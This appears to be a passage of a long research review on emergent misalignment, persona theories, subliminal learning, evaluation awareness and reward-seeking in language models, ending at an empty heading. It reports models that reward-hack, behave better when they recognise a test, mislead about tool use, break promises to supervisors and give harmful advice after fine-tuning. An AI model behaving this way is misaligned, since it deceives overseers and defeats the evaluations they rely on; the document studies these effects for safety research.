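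The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Both are old models, but Li, Dai and colleagues produced it in newer ones such as Qwen3.5-27B (*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, 2026). They also write that Betley and colleagues discovered the effect by accident, which suggests that researchers hadn't predicted it confidently enough to look for it. According to Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025), it was surprising because the words we would use for the training task, such as "producing insecure code", differ from those we would use for the result, such as "being generally evil". Predicting the result from the data requires a theory that connects the two.

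Betley and colleagues looked for the connection with two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither dataset seemed to cause broad misalignment. The second result is more informative because the model had learned to write the same insecure code. Betley and colleagues suggested that the purpose matters because it explains the code without any malice on the assistant's part.

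This method is the same as in the earlier behavioural experiments, except that the researcher varies the training data instead of the prompt. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used it to study the effect further by fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. Every bad dataset caused misalignment, while the matching good advice did not. After training on bad advice about cars, for example, the model suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. The effect also appeared with reinforcement learning, which trains the model on scores for its own answers instead of bad examples written by another model.

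But training data may not have to be malicious to cause misalignment. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports fine-tuning on odd aesthetic preferences and on scatological ones. Of the coherent answers to Betley and colleagues' questions, 5.9% and 4.5%, respectively, counted as misaligned, about the same as the 4.0% another team had found after training on insecure code. Rates vary a lot, however, and Turner and colleagues reached 40% with a 14-billion-parameter model.

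A single rate can also hide differences in what the models do. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tracked eight kinds of bad behaviour in eight models fine-tuned on thirteen datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates could differ greatly in how often they showed each kind. Wang and colleagues had already noticed that models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice.

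### What the standard questions missed

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the dataset with the legitimate purpose. They then asked the usual questions, but added that the user was preparing materials for a class and that the request was for legitimate purposes only. With these additions, an average of 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. A model trained on secure code stayed near zero when given the same additions, so the wording alone wasn't responsible. The effect was barely visible in GPT-4o, at 0.3%.

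So stating a harmless purpose had prevented most of the damage but, at least in GPT-4.1, had also made some of it depend on the context. Dubiński and colleagues produced the same pattern in other ways. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which contained a poisonous ingredient, all of them for fish. The model never gave a misaligned answer when asked what to do about boredom on a road trip, but it gave one 8.7% of the time when the trip was a fishing trip.

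They also trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary, helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions. When a system prompt (the standing instructions) told it to write its answer as a Python string, the rate rose to 25%.

The same difficulty affects attempts to repair a model. Wang and colleagues found that 120 examples of secure code brought GPT-4o's misalignment down to 0.1%. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 helpful conversations, and their model also looked nearly free of misalignment, but with the Python prompt it still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, compared with none before any of this training. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to fix a misaligned model almost at once, but largely because the good and bad examples differed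 in length. With that difference removed, the model could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

All these corrections came from better behavioural tests, and none required access to activations. But Dubiński and colleagues needed to know what was in the training data, because they chose prompts that resembled it. A customer who doesn't know that a model was trained on poisonous fish recipes has no reason to test it with questions about fishing trips.

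### Permission to cheat

Insecure code is an artificial example, since no company would train on it deliberately. Reward hacking is a more realistic one. If developers reward a model whenever its program passes the tests, training also reinforces tricks that pass the tests without solving the problem. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that learning to cheat this way, in the kind of reinforcement learning the company uses for its products, could also lead to emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues had already found a milder effect in a model that learned to cheat on real coding problems. It showed no broad malice, but it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

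Dubiński and colleagues describe how the Anthropic researchers substantially reduced the misalignment by changing the training prompt to say that reward hacking was allowed, a technique called inoculation prompting. The same behaviour earned the reward in both cases, and only its description had changed. Behavioural study had successfully predicted this effect, since results from the control dataset with the legitimate purpose had already suggested that such a change would help.

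Dubiński and colleagues then tested how far inoculation could go wrong. They used a dataset from Betley and colleagues' later work on "weird generalisation". It mixes 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 questions whose answers fit Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for a favourite composer. The 90 questions also include an instruction to answer in an unusual format. After training on this dataset, GPT-4.1 normally acted like ChatGPT, but when a question included that instruction, it gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time.

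Dubiński and colleagues added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to every training example as an inoculation. In nine of ten runs, the model then almost never claimed to be Hitler when it had no system prompt. It made the claim nearly every time when they put the instruction back, and at substantial rates even when they told it never to adopt an unexpected character. The model had apparently tied the behaviour to some of the instruction's words rather than its meaning. A different inoculation prompt worked much better, so one can't yet predict from the wording how well an inoculation will work.

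These experiments trained models to imitate fixed answers, most of them written by another model, whereas in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own answers. Dubiński and colleagues tested something closer to reinforcement learning by training GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers it had written itself. With the exact inoculation prompt, 11.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training answers. Prompts that only resembled the inoculation prompt no longer had any effect.

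### From medicine to home repairs

We can know the conditions for an effect without being able to predict its size. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) tried to predict size from behaviour alone. They fine-tuned five small models (up to 14 billion parameters) on unsafe advice about one subject and measured how often the models gave unsafe advice on that subject and on others.

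If p is the rate on the training subject and q the rate on another subject, their equation is

z(q) ≈ α + β z(p),

where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. Suppose that α is −0.5 and β is 0.6 for medicine and home repairs. A model that gives unsafe medical advice half the time should then give unsafe advice on repairs about 31% of the time, and one that does so 84% of the time should reach about 54%.

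For each pair of subjects, models from different companies fell close to the same line, regardless of how long or aggressive the training had been. Mukherjee and colleagues then fitted the line to four models and used it to predict the fifth model's rates. The line typically accounted for 67% of the variation in those rates for unsafe advice and 94% for sycophancy. Sycophancy was easier to predict because models became about as sycophantic on new subjects as on the one they had trained on. One exception to the shared line was OLMo-3, which had a slope of 0.16 when trained on extreme sports and tested on medicine, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other four models.

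The equation predicts successfully without any theory of what happens inside the model. But it needs p, which one can measure only after the training. By then one could usually measure q as well, so the equation mainly saves testing. It also applies only to pairs of subjects for which someone has already fitted the line. It would be most useful where q is expensive or dangerous to measure.

Mukherjee and colleagues also found a way to change the slope. When they trained only the last three layers of a network, unsafe medical advice spread to home repairs with a slope of 0.37, compared with 0.63 when they trained only the first three. The slope was lower for the last layers in all ten pairs of subjects. This method goes beyond behavioural study, which treats the model as a black box and so would not lead anyone to consider its layers. But Mukherjee and colleagues found the method by trying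 out different layers and counting unsafe answers, and they can't yet explain why it works.

### A villain among the features

Wang and colleagues studied why training on bad code leads a model to give bad advice. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations, then compared each feature's average activity before and after fine-tuning on bad data. They took 1,000 of the features that had become more active and steered the original model with each in turn. Ten stood out because adding them made GPT-4o misaligned and subtracting them made the misaligned models behave better.

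The most powerful of these features, which Wang and colleagues called the "toxic persona" feature, responded in ordinary text to quotations from morally questionable characters. Several of the others responded to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice. Wang and colleagues propose that GPT-4o had learned to represent such characters from the text it first trained on. Fine-tuning rewards insecure code, and strengthening one of these representations makes that code more likely, along with many other bad outputs. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found comparable features in four models with public weights. Steering with a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. When they searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

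This is the missing connecting theory, and steering gives it causal support. There was also some behavioural evidence for it. Reasoning models that Wang and colleagues had rewarded for bad answers sometimes wrote in their chain of thought that they were playing a "bad boy" character. A model's account of itself is weak evidence, for the reasons given earlier, but the features make this one much more credible.

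Wang and colleagues also present the toxic persona feature as an early warning. It became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while their behavioural test found no misalignment until the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. At least part of this advantage came from the weakness of the behavioural test, because Dubiński and colleagues later found misalignment in models trained on a mixture with 5% insecure code by asking for answers as Python strings. The feature still has one practical merit, since nobody had to guess the right prompt. However, Wang and colleagues had picked it out using models already known to be misaligned. They admit that finding an unknown problem would be harder, though the feature was also among the 100 that rose most when they looked only at the training data.

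Li and colleagues doubt that the misalignment has the same internal cause in every case. Soligo and colleagues had subtracted a model's average activations on good answers from those on misaligned ones, and reported that this difference pointed in nearly the same direction whichever bad dataset the model was trained on. Li and colleagues found the same for datasets of bad advice, but the direction from insecure code was almost unrelated to the one from bad medical advice. In one test, a version of OLMo trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time, and removing its own direction reduced this to 1.3%. Removing the direction from the insecure-code version instead raised it to 15.3%, so a developer who did this as a safety measure would have made the model worse.

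### Forecasts from the untrained model

Li and colleagues' own proposal comes closest to a forecast, because it uses only measurements of the model before training. They ran the model on the training prompts and averaged the activations to get a centre. They then ran it on several hundred other prompts and measured how far each one's activations were from the centre, using one minus the cosine of the angle between them. They predicted that the closer a prompt was to the training data, the more harmful the model's answer would be after training.

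It held in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, compared with only −0.07 for the models before training. These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works, because Li and colleagues averaged the prompts in groups of up to twenty, which removes much of the noise, and reported the layer with the best correlation, although many other layers showed the same pattern. Adding a random token to the end of a question, or paraphrasing it, could change the harmfulness of the answers considerably, and distance hardly predicted these changes. A direction that they fitted to the trained model's answers predicted them better, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.75, but researchers can fit it only after training.

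The result agrees well with Dubiński and colleagues' finding that prompts resembling the training data bring out misalignment. Measuring that resemblance may not require the model's activations. People or a different language model could rate how similar each prompt is to the training data, and if those ratings predicted harm equally well, a behavioural researcher could make the same forecast. Li and colleagues' other results suggest that the ratings would have to cover form as well as content. For example, training on bad medical advice rewritten as computer code caused considerably less misalignment than training on the original advice.

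Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, offer a way to forecast the effect of a whole dataset. To get a vector for evil, one runs the model with an instruction to be evil and again with an instruction to be kind, and subtracts the average activations. Adding the vector to the activations makes the model act out the trait. One can then score a dataset by how far its answers lie in the same direction:

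score = average of [a(xᵢ, yᵢ) − a(xᵢ, yᵢ′)] · v.

Here v is the vector, a is the model's activations, yᵢ is the dataset's answer to prompt xᵢ, and yᵢ′ is the answer the model would have given without further training. The formula subtracts the value for the model's own answer because some prompts, such as a question about a murderer, might produce a high value whatever the answer. A high score predicts that training will move the model towards the trait.

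The obvious alternative is to have another language model read the dataset and rate how evil it sounds. This is much cheaper and requires no access to activations, so the score is worth computing only if it catches harmful data that the other model would miss. Such data may well exist, since Wang and colleagues' subtly wrong advice would look less alarming to most readers than the cartoonishly wrong advice, but training on it did slightly more damage.

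The vectors may also help predict where a new habit will appear. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) studied models that learn something under one system prompt and then answer under the default one. The habit spread more widely when the persona vectors for the two prompts were closer together. When the researchers used unrelated web data to train a model to answer alike under both prompts, the vectors moved closer and later habits spread further. This is better evidence than a correlation, though the extra training may also have changed other things.

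### A preference hidden in numbers

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, reading the dataset doesn't help predict what a model will learn from it. They told a model, the teacher, that it loved cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded anything that wasn't a number, then fine-tuned a second copy of the model, the student, on the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often chose cats, though there was no visible reference to cats in the lists.

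In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect is real but easily lost when the fine-tuning setup changes. LoRA is a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, a correction of rank 8 has only 64,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16 million. With a teacher that loved wolves, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers at rank 32, compared with about 9% before training. At rank 2 it mentioned them in 1%, and at rank 512 in 10%. When Nief and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights, the effect disappeared.

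The student's preference for wolves also depended on the system prompt. A student trained with a prompt that called it ChatGPT chose wolves 98% of the time when given the same prompt, and less than 1% of the time when the prompt called it Qwen. A tester who used only the Qwen prompt would have concluded that the student had no preference for wolves.

Looking inside the model showed where the preference was stored. When Nief and colleagues switched the correction on only while the model processed the word "Qwen" in its system prompt, most of the effect remained, and very little remained when they switched it on everywhere except there. A behavioural researcher could have found that the name mattered by changing it, but not that most of the effect came from the early layers at that word.

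Still, behavioural study can identify which parts of the numbers pass on the preference. Schrodi and colleagues found that the student picks it up from the tokens at which teacher and student would make different predictions, and that leaving these tokens out of the training removes it. Researchers can find them by comparing the two models' token probabilities, without examining activations. But this requires access to the teacher, and a developer who downloads a dataset may not know which model wrote it. It is also unclear how much the problem matters for the largest models. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but they fine-tuned these through OpenAI's service, which doesn't disclose its method, so researchers outside OpenAI can't check whether LoRA was responsible there too.

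### Does training choose a character?

Several of these results suggest a psychological theory, which Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), all Anthropic researchers, set out in *The Persona Selection Model*. They think a language model learns from its original training text to simulate many characters, real and fictional, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant, which users mostly deal with. If they are right, we can predict what a training example will do by asking what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt, because the Assistant will become more like that character.

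We can put this in terms of Bayes' rule. Suppose the model initially treats the Assistant as 999 times more likely to be honest than malicious, and that an honest programmer leaves a serious flaw in 1% of programs and a malicious one in 50%. Each flawed program multiplies the odds of malice by 50, so after two of them malice is more likely than honesty. If the user asked for a flawed program, both characters would supply one, so the odds don't change. Marks and colleagues explain inoculation prompting this way. They compare it to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

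The theory covers a surprising range of cases. After one model learned to use archaic names for birds, it said that the United States has 38 states, as a person from the nineteenth century might. The theory also leads to advice that developers can test. If a model should keep its instructions secret, Marks and colleagues recommend training it to say it can't reveal them, because training it to say it has none would favour a character who lies.

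But my example left out careless programmers, who also write insecure code. The theory could have explained a merely careless Assistant just as easily. To predict which character the Assistant will take on, we would need to know how likely each one was before the training, and so far researchers have mostly inferred this from the result.

Marks and colleagues say that behaviour very unlike that of any person or fictional character would count against their theory. They attribute some apparent examples, such as a model's answer that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, to the model's limited ability to play a character, just as an author who thinks water boils at 50°C will write a scientist who thinks so too. This explanation is reasonable in each case, but if it can cover every strange behaviour, few observations could refute the theory. Subliminal learning is harder for the theory to explain, because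 the student model's preferences change even though no kind of character is noticeably more likely to continue a list with 412 than with 413.

Some of the support from 2026 is also fairly weak. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that persona vectors appear early in OLMo-3's pretraining and stay stable. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that probes detect emotion equally well before and after a model learns to be an assistant, and claims this as direct support for the theory. Both results fit the claim that the characters are there from the start, but fine-tuning might reuse old representations even if it didn't select a character.

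*Story Imprinting* (2026) provides a more demanding test. It fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people giving advice. In 100 of them, the helper responds to an insult by slipping harmful advice into a friendly answer. Afterwards, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which a user insulted it, and never when the user stayed polite. Models trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of the conversations with insults. In other stories, helpful characters had one odd habit and dismissive characters had another, and the model picked up the helpful characters' habit more often. A system prompt that made the model dismissive reversed this preference.

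The researchers think this may conflict with the persona selection model, and on a strict reading it does. Writing a story about a saboteur at a user's request is no sign that the author is one, so the Assistant shouldn't have changed. But the influence of resemblance fits the broader idea that the Assistant is one character among many and shares traits with the characters closest to it. The theory may be right about how the characters are related but wrong about how training changes them.

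Li and colleagues also object that if training on insecure code simply produced an evil character, the model should behave like one told to be evil. In all four models they tested, harmfulness after training fell with distance from the training data. When the models were instead instructed to be evil, the correlation between harmfulness and distance averaged close to zero, though it varied greatly between models. This is evidence against a single evil character that appears in every setting, but not against one that appears only in some. Dubiński and colleagues prefer the term conditional personas, and the Bayesian version can accommodate them, because if the data contain both insecure code and kind conversations, the best explanation is an Assistant that behaves badly only when programming. It is much harder to explain why an instruction never to adopt an unexpected character would lead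 a model to adopt the persona of Hitler.

Researchers need to test the theory on predictions made in advance, which they could do without access to activations. They could collect a hundred new datasets and ask people who don't know the results to describe the character each one suggests and forecast how that character would answer a fixed set of questions. They could then train the models and compare these forecasts with ones based only on how closely each question resembles the training data. If the people did no better, the characters would add nothing to prediction.

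## What can tests show if the model can tell it is being tested?

After Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes with poisoned fish, it gave misaligned answers about fishing trips but not about road trips. Testers could have discovered this by asking about fishing. Testing would be harder if the model behaved differently whenever it recognised a test, because any question might then bring out its good behaviour, and asking more questions might not help.

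Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell tests from real use, whether or not it acts on the difference. Suppose a model reveals private data in 5% of the conversations it takes to be real, and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognises nine tests in ten, testers will measure a rate of 0.5%, while the rate in real use may be close to 5%. Running more trials reduces sampling error but not this bias, so it would only make testers more confident in the wrong rate. The bound of 3/n on the failure rate after n trials without a failure doesn't help either, because recognisable test prompts are not a random sample of real ones.

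*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may behave better than usual because it recognises a test, or worse because it concludes that actions in a simulation have no consequences. In a test of ability, it may deliberately underperform or use its knowledge of the test to cheat.

### Two agents that pass the same tests

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) illustrates the problem using simulated agents that have to cross a grid without stepping in lava. In the test layouts, the bridge always has blue guardrails. In later layouts, the guardrails appear only half the time, though the lava is just as dangerous. One agent avoids the lava everywhere. The other follows the safe path when there are plenty of guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. Across 100,000 runs each, the first agent failed in 0.009% of the tests and the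 second in 0.008%. Outside the tests, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

The formal version of the argument describes any test in the same terms. A history h is a record of what the tester put in and what the model did in reply. An evaluation regime E is a finite test procedure, and H_E is the set of histories that it can produce. The signal z is anything the model can observe that is correlated with the regime, such as the guardrails or an exam-style question. A hypothesis θ specifies how the model would act after every possible history, tested or not, and π_θ(a | h, z) is the probability it gives to action a. The probability of recording a particular history of t steps is then

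P_θ(h) = ∫ P(z | E) ∏ P(oᵢ | hᵢ₋₁) π_θ(aᵢ | hᵢ₋₁, oᵢ, z) dz,

where oᵢ is the tester's input at step i, aᵢ is the model's action, and the product runs over all t steps.

Only the last factor depends on θ. If two hypotheses give that factor the same value for every history and signal that can occur in testing, each possible test result is as likely under one hypothesis as under the other. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the results favour neither. Santos-Grueiro calls a set of hypotheses that match in this way an indistinguishability set. This is another case of underdetermination, but here the model's own response to the test helps to produce it.

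The theorem assumes that the tester sees only a finite set of histories, that the model is flexible enough to act on the signal, and that two hypotheses agree throughout the tests but differ elsewhere. The first two conditions clearly hold for language models. The third is already most of the conclusion, so the proof is short, and it does not establish how likely the rival hypothesis is. A tester may have good reasons to think that a model behaves consistently, just as most of us have good reasons to think that the laws of physics will hold tomorrow.

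Santos-Grueiro doubts that a general preference for simple explanations is enough to rule out a model that changes its behaviour when it is given a sign that it is being tested, because such a model is easy to make. He demonstrated one that chose between two harmless labels, depending on whether its system prompt announced an evaluation. It chose the intended label every time when the announcement had the expected wording, but only 15.9% of the time when he paraphrased it. The demonstration proves that a language model can switch in this way, but not that ordinary training often produces one that does, let alone one that can recognise a test from subtle clues.

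Tests are still useful despite the theorem, because it concerns a fixed testing regime and testers can change theirs. The agent that took the shortcut must have failed nearly every time the guardrails were missing, so removing them from ten layouts would almost certainly have exposed it. Passing that test would rule out one rival hypothesis but leave others, such as that the agent reacts to the colour of the lava. Santos-Grueiro therefore thinks that passing a test supports a claim about behaviour under that kind of test, but doesn't prove how the model behaves everywhere. He also says that good behaviour doesn't imply deception.

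The same paper derives a limit on how much a model's behaviour can change between tests and real use. Let V be the largest difference in the probability of any behaviour, and let I be the information that the model's observations carry about which of the two it is in. Then

V ≤ √(2I).

If the model's observations carry no information about whether it is being tested, I is zero and the model must behave the same way in tests and in real use. Suppose an ideal guesser who saw what the model sees could tell tests from real use 55% of the time, where chance would give 50%. In the simplest case, I is then about 0.005 (using natural logarithms), and no behaviour can be more than 10 percentage points more common in real use than in tests. This is a good reason to make tests realistic, but it gives little assurance against disasters. Even this nearly perfect test would allow a failure that never occurs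 in testing and occurs in one real conversation in a hundred.

### How well do models recognise tests?

Actual tests are much easier to recognise than that. Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement in 2025, which Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues summarise. Needham's team showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked which came from tests. The highest AUROC, a measure on which guessing scores 0.5, was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of models working as agents.

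Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues measured how well twelve models could tell 413 test transcripts from 333 real ones. They had a list of twenty questions, such as whether anyone would suffer in the real world if the model's answer were subtly wrong. For each model, they used the combination of up to five questions that worked best on a fifth of the transcripts. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than each company's older ones.

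Some of this apparent ability may come from irrelevant clues. When the researchers had six models judge real conversations, all six rated those with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Differences between the models that wrote the replies accounted for 11% of the variation in the ratings. If a collection of real conversations comes mostly from Claude, a judge could do well partly by responding to Claude's style. *EvalDetectBench* includes a partial correction for this, but the scores above are uncorrected.

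The answers also depend on the question. On two sets of practical tasks, GPT-5.4 nearly always said the tasks were tests when asked about their origin, but hardly ever when asked about the motivation behind them. Both answers make sense, because a benchmark can consist of useful work. It isn't obvious which answer would affect the model's behaviour more.

Asking a model directly whether it is being tested probably gives an upper limit on what it would notice by itself, if it answers honestly. Noticing a test is also different from acting on it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 models with public weights, treats the two as separate questions and argues that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which one they concern.

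Models sometimes mention tests in their chain of thought without being asked. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a November talk by Hobbhahn (2025), described research by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. The rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late version of a model from an experimental OpenAI training run. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post that OpenAI also published, studied a broader habit of reasoning about how a task is graded or overseen. This habit grew in o3 and newer models during training meant to improve their capabilities. It grew in ability tests and games as well as in safety tests, so developers can apparently produce it without training on safety tests.

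How often a model mentions being tested is a poor measure of how well it recognises tests. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report released with the model in September 2025, includes results from two outside groups. The UK AI Security Institute found that the model commented on being in a test in 16.6% of the institute's scenarios, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4, but was no better than earlier models at picking out tests when asked. Apollo used different scenarios and found clear references to testing 58% of the time, compared with 22% for Claude Opus 4.1.

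A fall in the rate is just as ambiguous. Forkast reports that Apollo found such references in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests, or it may have recognised as many but written about them less, since a chain of thought can leave out things that influence the answer.

Developers have already lost some evidence because of this problem. Anthropic withheld the full results of tests for blackmail and other serious crimes from its system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, according to a passage quoted by the blogger Simon Willison. The model had often written that it was being tested, so Anthropic didn't trust the results to represent its behaviour in real situations of that kind. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment for the same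 reason.

### Suppressing the awareness

In Anthropic's own tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted deceptively twice in about 52,000 trials of scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a user for a crime. Earlier Claude models did so regularly. But Sonnet 4.5 was also more likely to consider that it might be in a test, so the improvement might partly come from recognising tests better.

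The model might recognise a test without saying so, so discarding the trials in which it mentioned one wouldn't settle this. Anthropic looked for directions in the model's activations related to recognising a scenario as artificial, and steered the model away from them. In some settings this increased its misaligned behaviour, especially its willingness to help with misuse and to go along with leading scenarios. Even in the worst case, it showed no more misaligned behaviour than Claude Opus 4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness explained some of the improvement, but not all of it.

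Anthropic suspects that recognising a test makes the model pay more attention to its ethical principles. It found no evidence here of concealed or strategic compliance, in which a model behaves well to mislead its testers. But even the innocent explanation creates much the same problem for estimating risk in real use, because the model may pay less attention to its principles when nothing looks like a test.

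Other steering results are broadly similar. Hobbhahn reports that removing evaluation awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding it reduced such behaviour. Changes in both directions are better causal evidence than a correlation between mentioning tests and behaving well. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that suppressing awareness made the model more willing to help with misuse but had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. Test results for different behaviours therefore seem to need different corrections.

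A steered model isn't exactly the model that people will use. Changing the activations may also disturb other mechanisms, including those that make the model refuse harmful requests, so researchers have to compare the results with those from steering in unrelated directions. Steering also requires white-box access, which outside testers usually lack. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) argues that evaluators should have more of this access, because evaluation awareness increasingly affects black-box tests for deception and similar behaviour.

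### Tests made from real conversations

Researchers who can study only a model's behaviour can try to remove the cues that reveal a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI using real ChatGPT conversations with identifying information removed. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had a new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for misbehaviour. To see whether these tests looked real, the researchers had GPT-5.2 write the replies and separate copies of it judge them.

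| Measure for GPT-5.2 | Real use | Simulated use | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoned about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |
| Wrote that it was in an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–27% in alignment tests |

The traditional tests were recognisable from obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to produce a file called solution.py. Some of the real conversations that the judge mistook for tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments.

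The close match is encouraging, but it comes from an easy case, because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations in which it had written all the earlier replies. Before a release, a new model has to continue conversations in which an older model wrote them, and *EvalDetectBench* found that a model's style affects how real a conversation looks. That effect persisted when the researchers replaced the last nine messages. A new model might therefore detect something odd in replies it supposedly wrote.

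Williams and colleagues also checked whether their tests predicted how models behaved after release. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates. Across this and earlier releases, forecasts and real rates were strongly correlated (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). Where a rate changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 comparable cases, while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so in 7.

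Forecasting the size of each rate was harder. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did about as well overall as assuming that nothing would change from the previous model, though it did better in 8 of the 11 categories that changed most. Its largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. The researchers traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and the real software, which better engineering might fix.

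Agents are harder to simulate because they change files and use online services, and letting an untested model do that for real could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues instead had another model invent the tools' responses. Without further help, the simulator rarely fooled a judge that had to pick the real run from a pair: the judge chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. When the simulator could also consult the original run, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only online services, this rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give.

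Even a realistic simulation can miss rare failures. A catastrophe that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Old conversations may also contain nothing like what users will do with a new model's abilities. And few outsiders have a company's private conversations, so the researchers also tried WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were typically off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, so outsiders could still learn something useful from public conversations.

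### Changing what the model believes about its grader

Another approach is to leave the signs of a test in place and compare two copies of a model that differ in what they believe. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) uses this approach to study models that do whatever they believe is rewarded by their grader, the automated process that scores their answers. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, such a model behaves exactly like one that follows the developers' intentions, so the two belong to the same indistinguishability set. Testers can separate them only where the grader and the developers disagree.

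Describing such a disagreement in the prompt may not work, because the description looks like a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated the contrast between what users and the grader preferred as a test, and wrote its code the way users liked. The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs beforehand. They fine-tuned one copy on invented documents which implied that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents that implied the reverse. Both copies then got the same coding task, which they could finish only by breaking a promise to their supervisor.

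They applied this method to two versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. The early version broke its promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 24% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. Both copies of each version saw the same task with the same signs of a test, so recognising the test can't by itself explain the difference. The copies' beliefs about the grader evidently affected whether they kept the promise, and the effect was much larger after further training.

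The gap is more informative than the rates. Both copies of the early version broke the promise much less often than they had before reading any documents, probably because the documents made honesty more prominent. So 9% doesn't estimate how often the late version would break a promise in ordinary use. The results also don't show how the released o3 behaves, because it did have safety training.

This method requires fine-tuning the model, so it needs more than black-box access, but it doesn't require anyone to interpret the activations. The researchers checked it on models whose aims they already knew. They also tried it on a version of gpt-oss-120b that someone else had trained to cheat on tests. Beliefs about the grader shifted that version's behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A gap of zero would be harder to interpret, because it could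 mean either that the model's beliefs about the grader don't affect its behaviour or that the documents failed to change those beliefs. Asking both copies what the grader rewards would partly check this, though their answers could come from memory of the documents that has no effect on how they act.

### Watching the model in use

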